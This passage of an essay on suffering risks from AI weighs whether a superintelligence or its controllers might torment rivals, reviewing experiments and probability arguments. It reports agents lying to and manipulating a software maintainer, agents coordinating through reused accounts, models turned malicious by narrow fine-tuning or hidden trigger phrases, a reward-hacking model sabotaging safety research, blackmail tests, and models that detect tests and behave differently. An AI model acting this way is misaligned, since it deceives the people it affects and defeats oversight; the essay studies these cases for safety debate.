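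AISI describes deception and manipulation, but no threats to hurt anyone. The agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle and lying as one way around it. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. If agents can organise themselves like this, a person who obstructs one may soon have to deal with several.

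### Malice that spreads from narrow training

The experiments that have produced behaviour closest to malice first altered the model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples did not concern cruelty or how an AI should treat people. But when the researchers asked the trained model a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The trained model said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

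The effect seems to depend on the intention the examples imply. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, training on the same code did not make the model malicious. The researchers could also link the change to a trigger phrase, so the model gave malicious answers only when the phrase appeared. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have thought the model was safe.

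Researchers at OpenAI later found part of the cause, a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally bad characters in its training text. The model gave more malicious answers when they strengthened this pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. They could also restore normal behaviour by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

The harmful training therefore seems to bring out a character the model could already imitate. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains how developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, and describes the first version of the assistant character as rather thin. Human writing also contains many villains, and a little training may be enough to make a model answer like one.

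Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that the model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which also suggests that the tendency partly exists beforehand. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong examples of this.

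A similar effect can occur without training on deliberately harmful answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with imaginary criminals. The researchers had told the model about ways to cheat, but it learned to use them while training on tasks taken from Anthropic's real training. The misbehaviour fell sharply when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, presumably because cheating no longer implied that the model was a bad character.

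An agent that can send messages and run code can do real harm even if it is only playing a role. But the possibility of role-play somewhat weakens the evidence that these models have a stable goal of hurting people. A character may disappear when the conversation changes, while an agent with a stable goal would keep pursuing it. Most of the malicious answers were also single replies to questions, and the original experiments did not test whether the model would sacrifice another goal to hurt someone.

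If 6,000 examples of bad code can make a model malicious by accident, a cruel person who controls its training could probably make it malicious on purpose at little expense. The change is easy to reverse, but that helps only if the person in control wants to reverse it.

### Tests of spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes developing concrete tests for spite and changing AI training to discourage it. The post describes four ways training might select for spiteful goals. It also considers which kinds of punishment developers should want AIs to use, since they need to avoid encouraging vengefulness while keeping an AI able to deter others. One possible drawback of reducing spite, according to the post, is that misaligned competitors might offer worse deals to an aligned AI they saw as less spiteful.

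Many experiments with games do not separate spite from strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini retaliated against opponents who defected and exploited those who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it was disastrous for them. Retaliation in a repeated game can persuade the opponent to cooperate next time, so Gemini's retaliation might be strategic even if it looks vengeful.

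A cleaner test would remove any future benefit from harming the other player. Suppose a model plays a single game that nobody else will hear about, and it can choose either $10 for each player or $9 for itself and nothing for the other player. A model that cared only about its own money would take the $10. If it repeatedly gave up a dollar to leave the other player with nothing, that would be evidence of spite, provided it understood the rules and was not playing a role.

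The ultimatum game comes close to testing how a model treats someone who stands in its way. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything, so a person who rejects a stingy offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) used language models to simulate how people with various names would respond. The larger models accepted fair offers and often rejected very unfair ones, much as humans do. But the researchers had asked the models to imitate people, so the result shows that the models can reproduce human vengefulness, not that they act vengefully without being asked to.

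None of these studies found a model that sought suffering for its own sake without training or instructions that pushed it in that direction. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because few of the studies tested for it. Models have also produced unexplained hostile messages. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a Michigan student who had asked for homework help that he was a burden on society and should die. Google called the message nonsensical and said it violated company policies. The student had not asked for hostility, but a single reply is weak evidence about whether a model has any lasting aim.

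### From these systems to a superintelligence

The findings about coercion are more likely to apply to a superintelligence than those about malice. Almost any goal can give an AI a reason to coerce people, whereas malice seems to depend on details of training, such as whether the examples imply bad intentions. Developers might train a superintelligence in a completely different way, which could make malice more or less likely.

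Greater capability could also change how an AI deals with obstacles. The agents in these cases used secrets, insults and lies partly because they had few other means. A superintelligence might get its code accepted by writing code so useful that nobody would want to refuse it, or by taking over the project's computers. It might also be able to hold people captive, which no existing agent can do, so the experiments cannot show what an AI would do with complete power over someone.

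The trend so far is mixed. Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail anyone in the company's own test, but a more capable Anthropic model invented people to manipulate a real maintainer. Training may have removed a familiar kind of misconduct but not the tendency to try whatever might work. Or it may have reduced that tendency in most situations, and AISI's unusual conditions exposed what remained. These two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they come from different tasks with different safeguards.

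Models' awareness of being tested will probably become a bigger problem as they improve. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse. Researchers can do this only if they can find that activity, and a superintelligence might recognise a test without any sign they could detect. If it had a reason to hide its intentions, it could treat every simulated opponent well and still be dangerous to real ones.

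## Why the worst cases are hard to rule out

Experiments on existing models can't settle how a superintelligence would treat its creators' rivals if they were completely in its power. People therefore rely on general arguments, and often on suspicions about why the other side believes what it does. They also tend to confuse three claims: that a superintelligence could torment these rivals, that the chance of this is large enough to justify action, and that it will probably happen.

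### What each claim would need

A single scenario that breaks no law of nature, such as a vengeful dictator with an obedient superintelligence, is enough to show that the outcome is possible. A critic would have to rule out every such scenario. Proof that no computer program can suffer, for example, would rule out the scenarios with trillions of digital victims, but not one in which the victims are a few hundred captured engineers.

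Whether the chance is large enough to act on depends partly on how demanding the action is. A developer can test its models for spite with a few researchers' time, so even a small chance of a spiteful superintelligence might justify the test. A worldwide halt to AI development would need a much stronger case, though people who want one usually have other reasons too. The case for either measure needs a rough estimate of the chance and some evidence that the measure would reduce it.

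Showing that torment is likely would require evidence that most plausible futures lead to it, such as the same cruel behaviour in many differently trained systems, or forecasts from people with a good record on similar questions. Neither exists, and few writers claim that torment is likely. The main exceptions are those who oppose alignment because they expect that almost anyone who controlled an aligned superintelligence would torment somebody.

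People can't always ignore an outcome just because it is unlikely. Any particular flight is extremely unlikely to crash, but airlines still spend a great deal on preventing crashes. They can use decades of accident records to decide how much to spend, and nobody has anything like that for superintelligence.

### The charge of wishful thinking

Some people who worry about s-risks think others dismiss them because the subject is unbearable. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor write that people flinch from horrific possibilities and overestimate the chance that what they want will happen. Working to prevent the worst futures also means thinking about misery all the time, which can be demotivating or even lead to depression. Preventing extinction is easier to care about because it would save one's own life and family. The victims of an s-risk may live in the distant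 future and have strange minds that arouse little sympathy.

A wish for the world to be just might have a similar effect. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. Students who could not stop the shocks thought less of her than students who could. Lerner argued that people want to believe everyone gets what they deserve, so they find fault with victims they cannot help. Endless torment of innocent people would contradict that belief. However, the experiment showed students misjudging the victim's character, which doesn't establish that people misjudge the probability of suffering. The same belief can also make torment easier to imagine when the victims are thought to deserve it, as in the idea of hell.

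Some people admit that they avoid the subject. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, an online post about why so few people work on s-risks, said they had deep trauma related to pain and avoided the topic out of fear, and guessed that a few alignment researchers do the same. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post also discouraged discussion, although he deleted it to protect readers, not to reassure himself. Another commenter offered the simpler explanation that people are complacent about anything that doesn't obviously and immediately affect them or their families.

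The best psychological evidence comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). In five experiments, 1,714 participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous and disappeared when they signalled a possible gain. Paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

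Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking when evidence was ambiguous and extra effort did little to clarify it. Both conditions hold for superintelligence, where the evidence is far more ambiguous than the on-screen patterns in their study. However, their participants faced harm to themselves within minutes. If anxiety causes wishful thinking, people who feel no anxiety about digital minds in the year 3000 should not be prone to it, and their lack of interest may just be indifference.

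The charge of wishful thinking is also less plausible for some of the people it is aimed at. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would torment people, but they expect it to kill everyone. A quick death may be a more comforting prospect than endless pain, but people who mainly wanted comfort would be unlikely to conclude that everyone will die.

A belief can be true even if people hold it out of wishful thinking. The argument that an indifferent AI has no reason to torment anyone depends on what goals AIs are likely to have, and the feelings of the people who make it don't affect its strength. Evidence of wishful thinking does give us a reason to put less trust in a widespread feeling that such things don't happen, but we still have to judge what a superintelligence would do from the arguments.

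### Vivid stories and religious hell

Sceptics can make the opposite charge, that people overestimate the risk of the worst cases. People judge events as more likely when examples come to mind easily, and torture is easy to picture. Detail can also make a story more convincing when it should make it less so. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break with or without an invasion.

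A story in which an AI captures the staff of a rival laboratory, copies their brains and torments the copies is open to the same error. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. DiGiovanni (2026) also suggests in *Cluelessness* that people may disproportionately consider hypotheses they happen to find interesting. A vengeful machine is much more interesting than one that ignores its defeated enemies, so writers have probably explored it more thoroughly than its probability warrants.

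The resemblance to hell adds to the suspicion. A commenter on *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* warned that the comparison would make people dismiss s-risks as religious apocalypse in scientific language. The post's author replied that the audience had to include the Trump administration, so a connection to religion might strengthen the case. The resemblance is almost no evidence for or against the risk. People told stories about eternal punishment for thousands of years without a superintelligence to inspire them, so they would probably tell this one whether or not it was true. But the idea of hell could influence what happens, because a fanatic might try to build it and language models are trained on text about it.

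*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* openly recommends talking about extreme suffering because of the effect this would have on powerful people. According to the post, when leaders are warned that AI could cause extinction, they conclude that it is a powerful weapon they should get first. It also suggests that some older leaders want AI to advance quickly so that it can make them immortal before they die, and that a risk of endless suffering would make this less attractive. It proposes that people ask leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

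The warning may still be true, since people can have tactical reasons for saying true things. But if campaigners choose a message because it frightens people, its spread is no evidence that it is accurate. The tactic might also fail. One commenter doubted that the reason leaders were ignoring the warnings was that the deaths of their children and grandchildren didn't sound bad enough. Another pointed out that many people think of climate change as an extinction risk and seem to be motivated by that.

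### The complaint that nobody can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more serious complaint about method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about extinction. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They do not expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should make predictions about existing models. In their view, the book's theory is compatible with whatever those models do. If a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares can say it is playing a role. Barnett and colleagues call this approach "more theology than science" and compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone.

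They also reject the idea that developers will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. They expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. They compare these stages to a company such as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems at each stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

A reader replied that some arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers do produce it in a weaker system, critics call the experiment artificial. This is a fair account of how people responded to the blackmail tests. Still, sceptics cannot refute a claim that dangerous behaviour appears only in systems too powerful to study, so it deserves less confidence than a claim that has survived attempts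 to refute it.

Nobody can currently test the claim that a superintelligence would never torment its creators' rivals, either, so a person who is certain of it has no better evidence than a person who is certain of the opposite. The objection that such claims can't be tested is strongest against high probability estimates. It barely weakens the claim that torment is possible, because that claim doesn't predict that torment will happen.

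One of Barnett and colleagues' arguments makes deliberate cruelty more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares cited cases of models behaving badly, such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that AIs have alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism, cheating and flattery are distinctly human. If they are right, there is less reason to fear an AI that kills everyone because it cares only about something like paperclips. But people hold grudges and take revenge, and an AI with human motives might do the same. One reader noted that a human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous. Barnett and colleagues would reply that such behaviour is rare in current models and that developers can train it away. That may be true, but this defence is different from arguing that an AI would not care about people at all.

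Some parts of the argument that a superintelligence could torment its creators' rivals are also easier to test than the whole. For example, researchers can check whether a particular kind of training makes models spiteful.

### Adding up steps and routes

Critics often point out that a great deal has to happen before a superintelligence torments anyone. Suppose there are five necessary steps:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
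2. Some of its rivals are still alive and within its reach.
3. The AI or its controller has a reason to make them suffer.
4. Nothing stops it, such as training, the law or another power.
5. It continues long enough for the suffering to become extreme.

If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, multiplying them gives about a 3 per cent chance of all five happening. At 5 per cent each, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. The result is very sensitive to these figures, which nobody knows, so whether the risk seems worth taking seriously depends on how plausible someone finds each step.

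Multiplying the chances of a series of steps is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often forget this and make the later figures too low. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the next year. One success does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50 per cent.

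The steps towards torment could depend on each other in the same way. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually likely to seek power and get it. A ruler like that would be more likely to have a motive for torment, to remove the safeguards against it and to continue it once it started.

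Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone like this ends up in charge, and that each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance if they do and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 per cent. If the chance of such a ruler is only 5 per cent, and each step has about half a per cent chance without one, each step has a 5 per cent chance overall.

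| Chance of each step | All five, if the steps are independent | All five, if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3% | about 30% |
| 5% | about 3 in 10 million | about 3% |

In the bottom row, the shared cause makes the outcome almost 100,000 times as likely. Dependence can also make it less likely. For example, terror is most useful to an AI that can easily punish its rivals while they can still obstruct it, but those two conditions are rarely true at the same time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of both could be well below the 25 per cent that multiplying would give.

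The total also has to include every route to the outcome. An AI might torment rivals as a threat, because its controllers hate them, or out of its own malice. If each route has a 3 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent. The total is lower if all three depend on a shared condition. If that condition has a 10 per cent chance, and each route then independently has a 30 per cent chance, the total is about 6.6 per cent. If the three could only happen together, the total would be 3 per cent.

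People handle such totals badly, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay. In research it cites by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, people rated the chance that at least one of several events would happen as lower than the chance of a particular event in the group, which can't be true. This is the reverse of the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made. People can therefore overrate a detailed story about torment while underrating the chance that some form of it will happen.

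But if every route is extremely unlikely, adding a few more still leaves the total risk very small, because the total is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Three routes at 3 in 10 million each give at most 9 in 10 million. An argument that the risk is substantial has to show that at least one route is fairly plausible or that there are an enormous number of routes.

### Published estimates

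Numerical estimates of s-risks are rare, and the available ones are guesses. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the chance of an s-risk at 0.1 to 10 per cent between the time of writing and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. Its author thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that several powerful AIs would emerge at around the same time, and guessed that an s-risk was 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that. These figures imply a range of 0.9 to 9 per cent, which the author widened, mostly by lowering the bottom end.

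The guess was based on the idea that one failure of coordination might start a war, even if the AI responsible had only 1 per cent of the others' power. But a war between AIs would not always cause astronomical suffering. AIs that cared only about paperclips, for example, could not blackmail each other by hurting people. The guess also covers s-risks from AI in general, so the chance of a deliberate one would be lower, but it excludes atrocities too small to count as s-risks.

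Kokotajlo's figure of about 1 in 30,000 was only for an AI that maximised the opposite of human values, so it would make no sense to average it with the broader estimate. Estimates of "doom" are even less useful here. *Varieties of Doom* cites its writer's occasional estimate of 12 per cent, but warns that the word combines several different ideas. Even MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90 per cent likely does not limit the chance of an s-risk to 10 per cent, because an AI could kill everyone and then create digital minds that suffer.

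Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, privately told them they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor also expected more happiness than suffering, if one counts the two equally, but thought this ratio far too high. They argued that nobody could have enough evidence for it when there might be causes of suffering that nobody had thought of. Even that ratio would allow for 10²⁹ unhappy lives in a future with 10³⁵ equally intense happy ones.

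Researchers have tried much harder to estimate the likelihood of other catastrophes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, by Beard, Rowe and Fox, reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compares the methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, and usefulness to policymakers. One person's guess multiplied by another guess would score poorly for rigour. It may still be useful as a record of what somebody believes, but it is not a sound basis for a major policy.

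### Deciding without a reliable number

The usual way to make decisions under uncertainty is to compare expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability. Suppose a safety measure costs as much as a programme that would save 1,000 people from torture, and might prevent a disaster in which a billion people would be tortured. The measure is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than one in a million. This calculation is useful even without an exact probability, because experts might still agree on whether the reduction is above or below that level.

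The method becomes much less useful when the number of victims is astronomical. For a disaster with 10²⁵ victims, supposedly the number of minds one star could support, the measure is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in 10²². Nobody can tell such a tiny reduction from none, or from an equally tiny increase. The calculation would therefore justify paying for almost any measure someone could connect to the disaster.

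The same problem arises in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger can always outweigh the target's doubts by threatening a bigger harm. Nobody is making a threat here, but a huge number of possible victims affects the calculation in the same way. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* considers the most obvious solution, which is to ignore extremely small probabilities. But cutoffs of one in a million, one in a billion and one in a trillion all seem arbitrary.

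The result would also depend on how people divided up the possibilities. Suppose they ignored anything less likely than one in a million, and a disaster could happen in 10,000 separate ways, each with a one in 10 million chance. They would ignore every one of them, although the total chance of the disaster would be about one in a thousand. To avoid this, they would have to apply the rule to the disaster as a whole.

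The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks as a whole are likely enough to meet any reasonable threshold. They could come about in many ways, from familiar causes such as tyranny, war and factory farming, and new technology keeps increasing the harm people can do to each other and to animals. The Center also mentions the possible size of future populations, though this mostly affects how many would suffer in a disaster rather than whether one would occur.

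This is a reasonable case for taking s-risks in general seriously, but it does not extend to the deliberate torment of rivals, because much of its strength comes from suffering that nobody intends, such as factory farming on other planets. The combined chance of all s-risks could be high even if the chance of this one is very low. The case for taking this one seriously has to rely on the long history of cruel rulers and coercion, and on the very little that is known about AI motives.

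#### Imprecise probabilities and unawareness

Another approach is to use a range instead of a single number. A person with no good reason to prefer 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent could treat every figure between them as reasonable. If a measure looks worthwhile across the whole range, the person can adopt it without choosing a figure. If it looks worthwhile at one end and harmful at the other, the person can't decide from the range alone.

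Many measures against deliberate cruelty may either reduce or increase the risk of extreme suffering. Better alignment would make an AI less likely to turn on people, but it could also make the AI more obedient to a cruel controller. Partial success could produce a near miss, an AI whose values are almost right but still lead to extreme suffering. Suppose alignment research could reduce the chance of extreme suffering by up to 2 in 1,000 through one route and increase it by up to 1 in 1,000 through another. Its overall effect could be anything from a reduction of 2 in 1,000 to an increase of 1 in 1,000.

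DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worse than this, because of what he calls unawareness. People can describe many possible futures only in very rough terms, such as "misaligned AIs take over", and nobody has thought of some others at all. He holds that a person needs grounds to expect that an action has better total consequences before preferring it for the good of everyone, everywhere. A person who understands those consequences too roughly has no such grounds, and DiGiovanni thinks everyone's understanding of effects across the whole future is that rough. He concludes that concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

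DiGiovanni argues, against one reply, that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is no reason to think they cancel out exactly. This also weakens Althaus and Gloor's appeal to unknown causes of suffering. Such causes may well exist, but there may also be unknown reasons why powerful AIs would avoid cruelty, and we don't know how to weigh one against the other.

Other critics think that rational people should always assign a single probability to an event. One commenter on *Cluelessness* cites a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, who imagined two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose someone thinks the chance of the event is somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the first bet has an expected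 loss of $5, and at 10 per cent, the second has an expected loss of $7.50. That person could therefore refuse both bets and miss the certain $5 gain.

Elga's example shows that someone who uses a range of probabilities needs a sensible rule for making decisions, and philosophers have proposed several. It does not show which single number to use for something like an s-risk. A person who picked 1 per cent would avoid the problem with the bets, but the number would still be arbitrary.

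DiGiovanni's conclusion is extreme, and many people will think it more likely that one of his premises is wrong. The premise about understanding is the most doubtful, at least for events in the near future. His guide to s-risks gives the reply that some events could lock the world into a better or worse condition for a very long time, so people might only need to predict what would make those events more likely. In *Cluelessness*, he objects that people understand too little about both those conditions and how to bring them about.

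His argument also applies only to reasons based on the total good. He says that rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people. An engineer can refuse to build a system for torturing prisoners without calculating its effects on other galaxies. A government can protect an AI laboratory's staff from threats, because governments have pursued similar limited goals before. The argument therefore weakens the case for trying to influence the distant future much more than the case for trying to prevent cruelty on a smaller scale.

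#### Precaution

People who distrust all these calculations may prefer precaution, which means guarding against severe and irreversible harm before anyone can prove it will happen. This works badly when every option could lead to severe harm. For example, delaying a careful developer might let a ruthless one get ahead.

A precaution is easier to defend when it requires little sacrifice and would be useful even if the risk were zero. Protecting model weights from theft is useful anyway, because thieves could do many other kinds of damage with them. A ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering would prevent hardly anything that decent people want to do. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes never building AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering, which is far too broad, because almost any AI capable enough to run a hospital or a power grid could cause suffering if it misbehaved.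 The post's narrower demand, that people must always be able to stop and correct a system, is more practical.

### Observations that should change people's minds

How much an observation should change the probability of a claim depends on how much more or less likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model is spiteful. A spiteful model would fail a certain test 80 per cent of the time, and a harmless one would fail it 10 per cent of the time by misunderstanding the rules. If the model fails, the chance that it is spiteful rises to about 8 in 1,000. If it passes, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,500. But if a spiteful model could recognise the test and pass as often as a harmless one, the chance would stay at 1 in 1,000 after a pass.

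The most worrying result would be unprompted spite in models from several developers, especially if it became more common as the models grew more capable. It would also be strong evidence of malice if an agent kept attacking someone who had already given in. Malice in the AI itself would become much less likely if many kinds of training produced no spite and researchers could inspect a model's goals well enough to rule out hidden spite.

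Judging the risk of strategic threats requires different evidence. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* suggests that regulators should intervene whenever a system makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates people's emotions to keep control. By that standard, they should already have acted on the blackmail tests of 2025. But simple threats are common in human writing, so seeing a model make one shouldn't raise our estimate of the probability of extreme cruelty very much. Seeing AI agents carry out threats against each other after negotiations failed, even when doing so also harmed themselves, would be more informative. If they reliably reached agreements and could verify each other's promises, a conflict between superintelligences would be less likely to involve hostages.

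The danger from cruel controllers depends mostly on politics. It would rise if a government ordered a developer to remove a model's refusal to take part in torture, or if one person gained sole command of the most capable systems. It would fall if several institutions had to approve any change to such a model and outsiders could check that they had. These political conditions are easier to interpret than tests on models, because a model can behave differently when observed in a way that a law or a chain of command can't, although officials can hide what they are doing.

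Evidence about whether programs can suffer would mainly change our estimate of how much harm is possible. We couldn't use it to determine whether a superintelligence or its controllers would want to hurt anyone.
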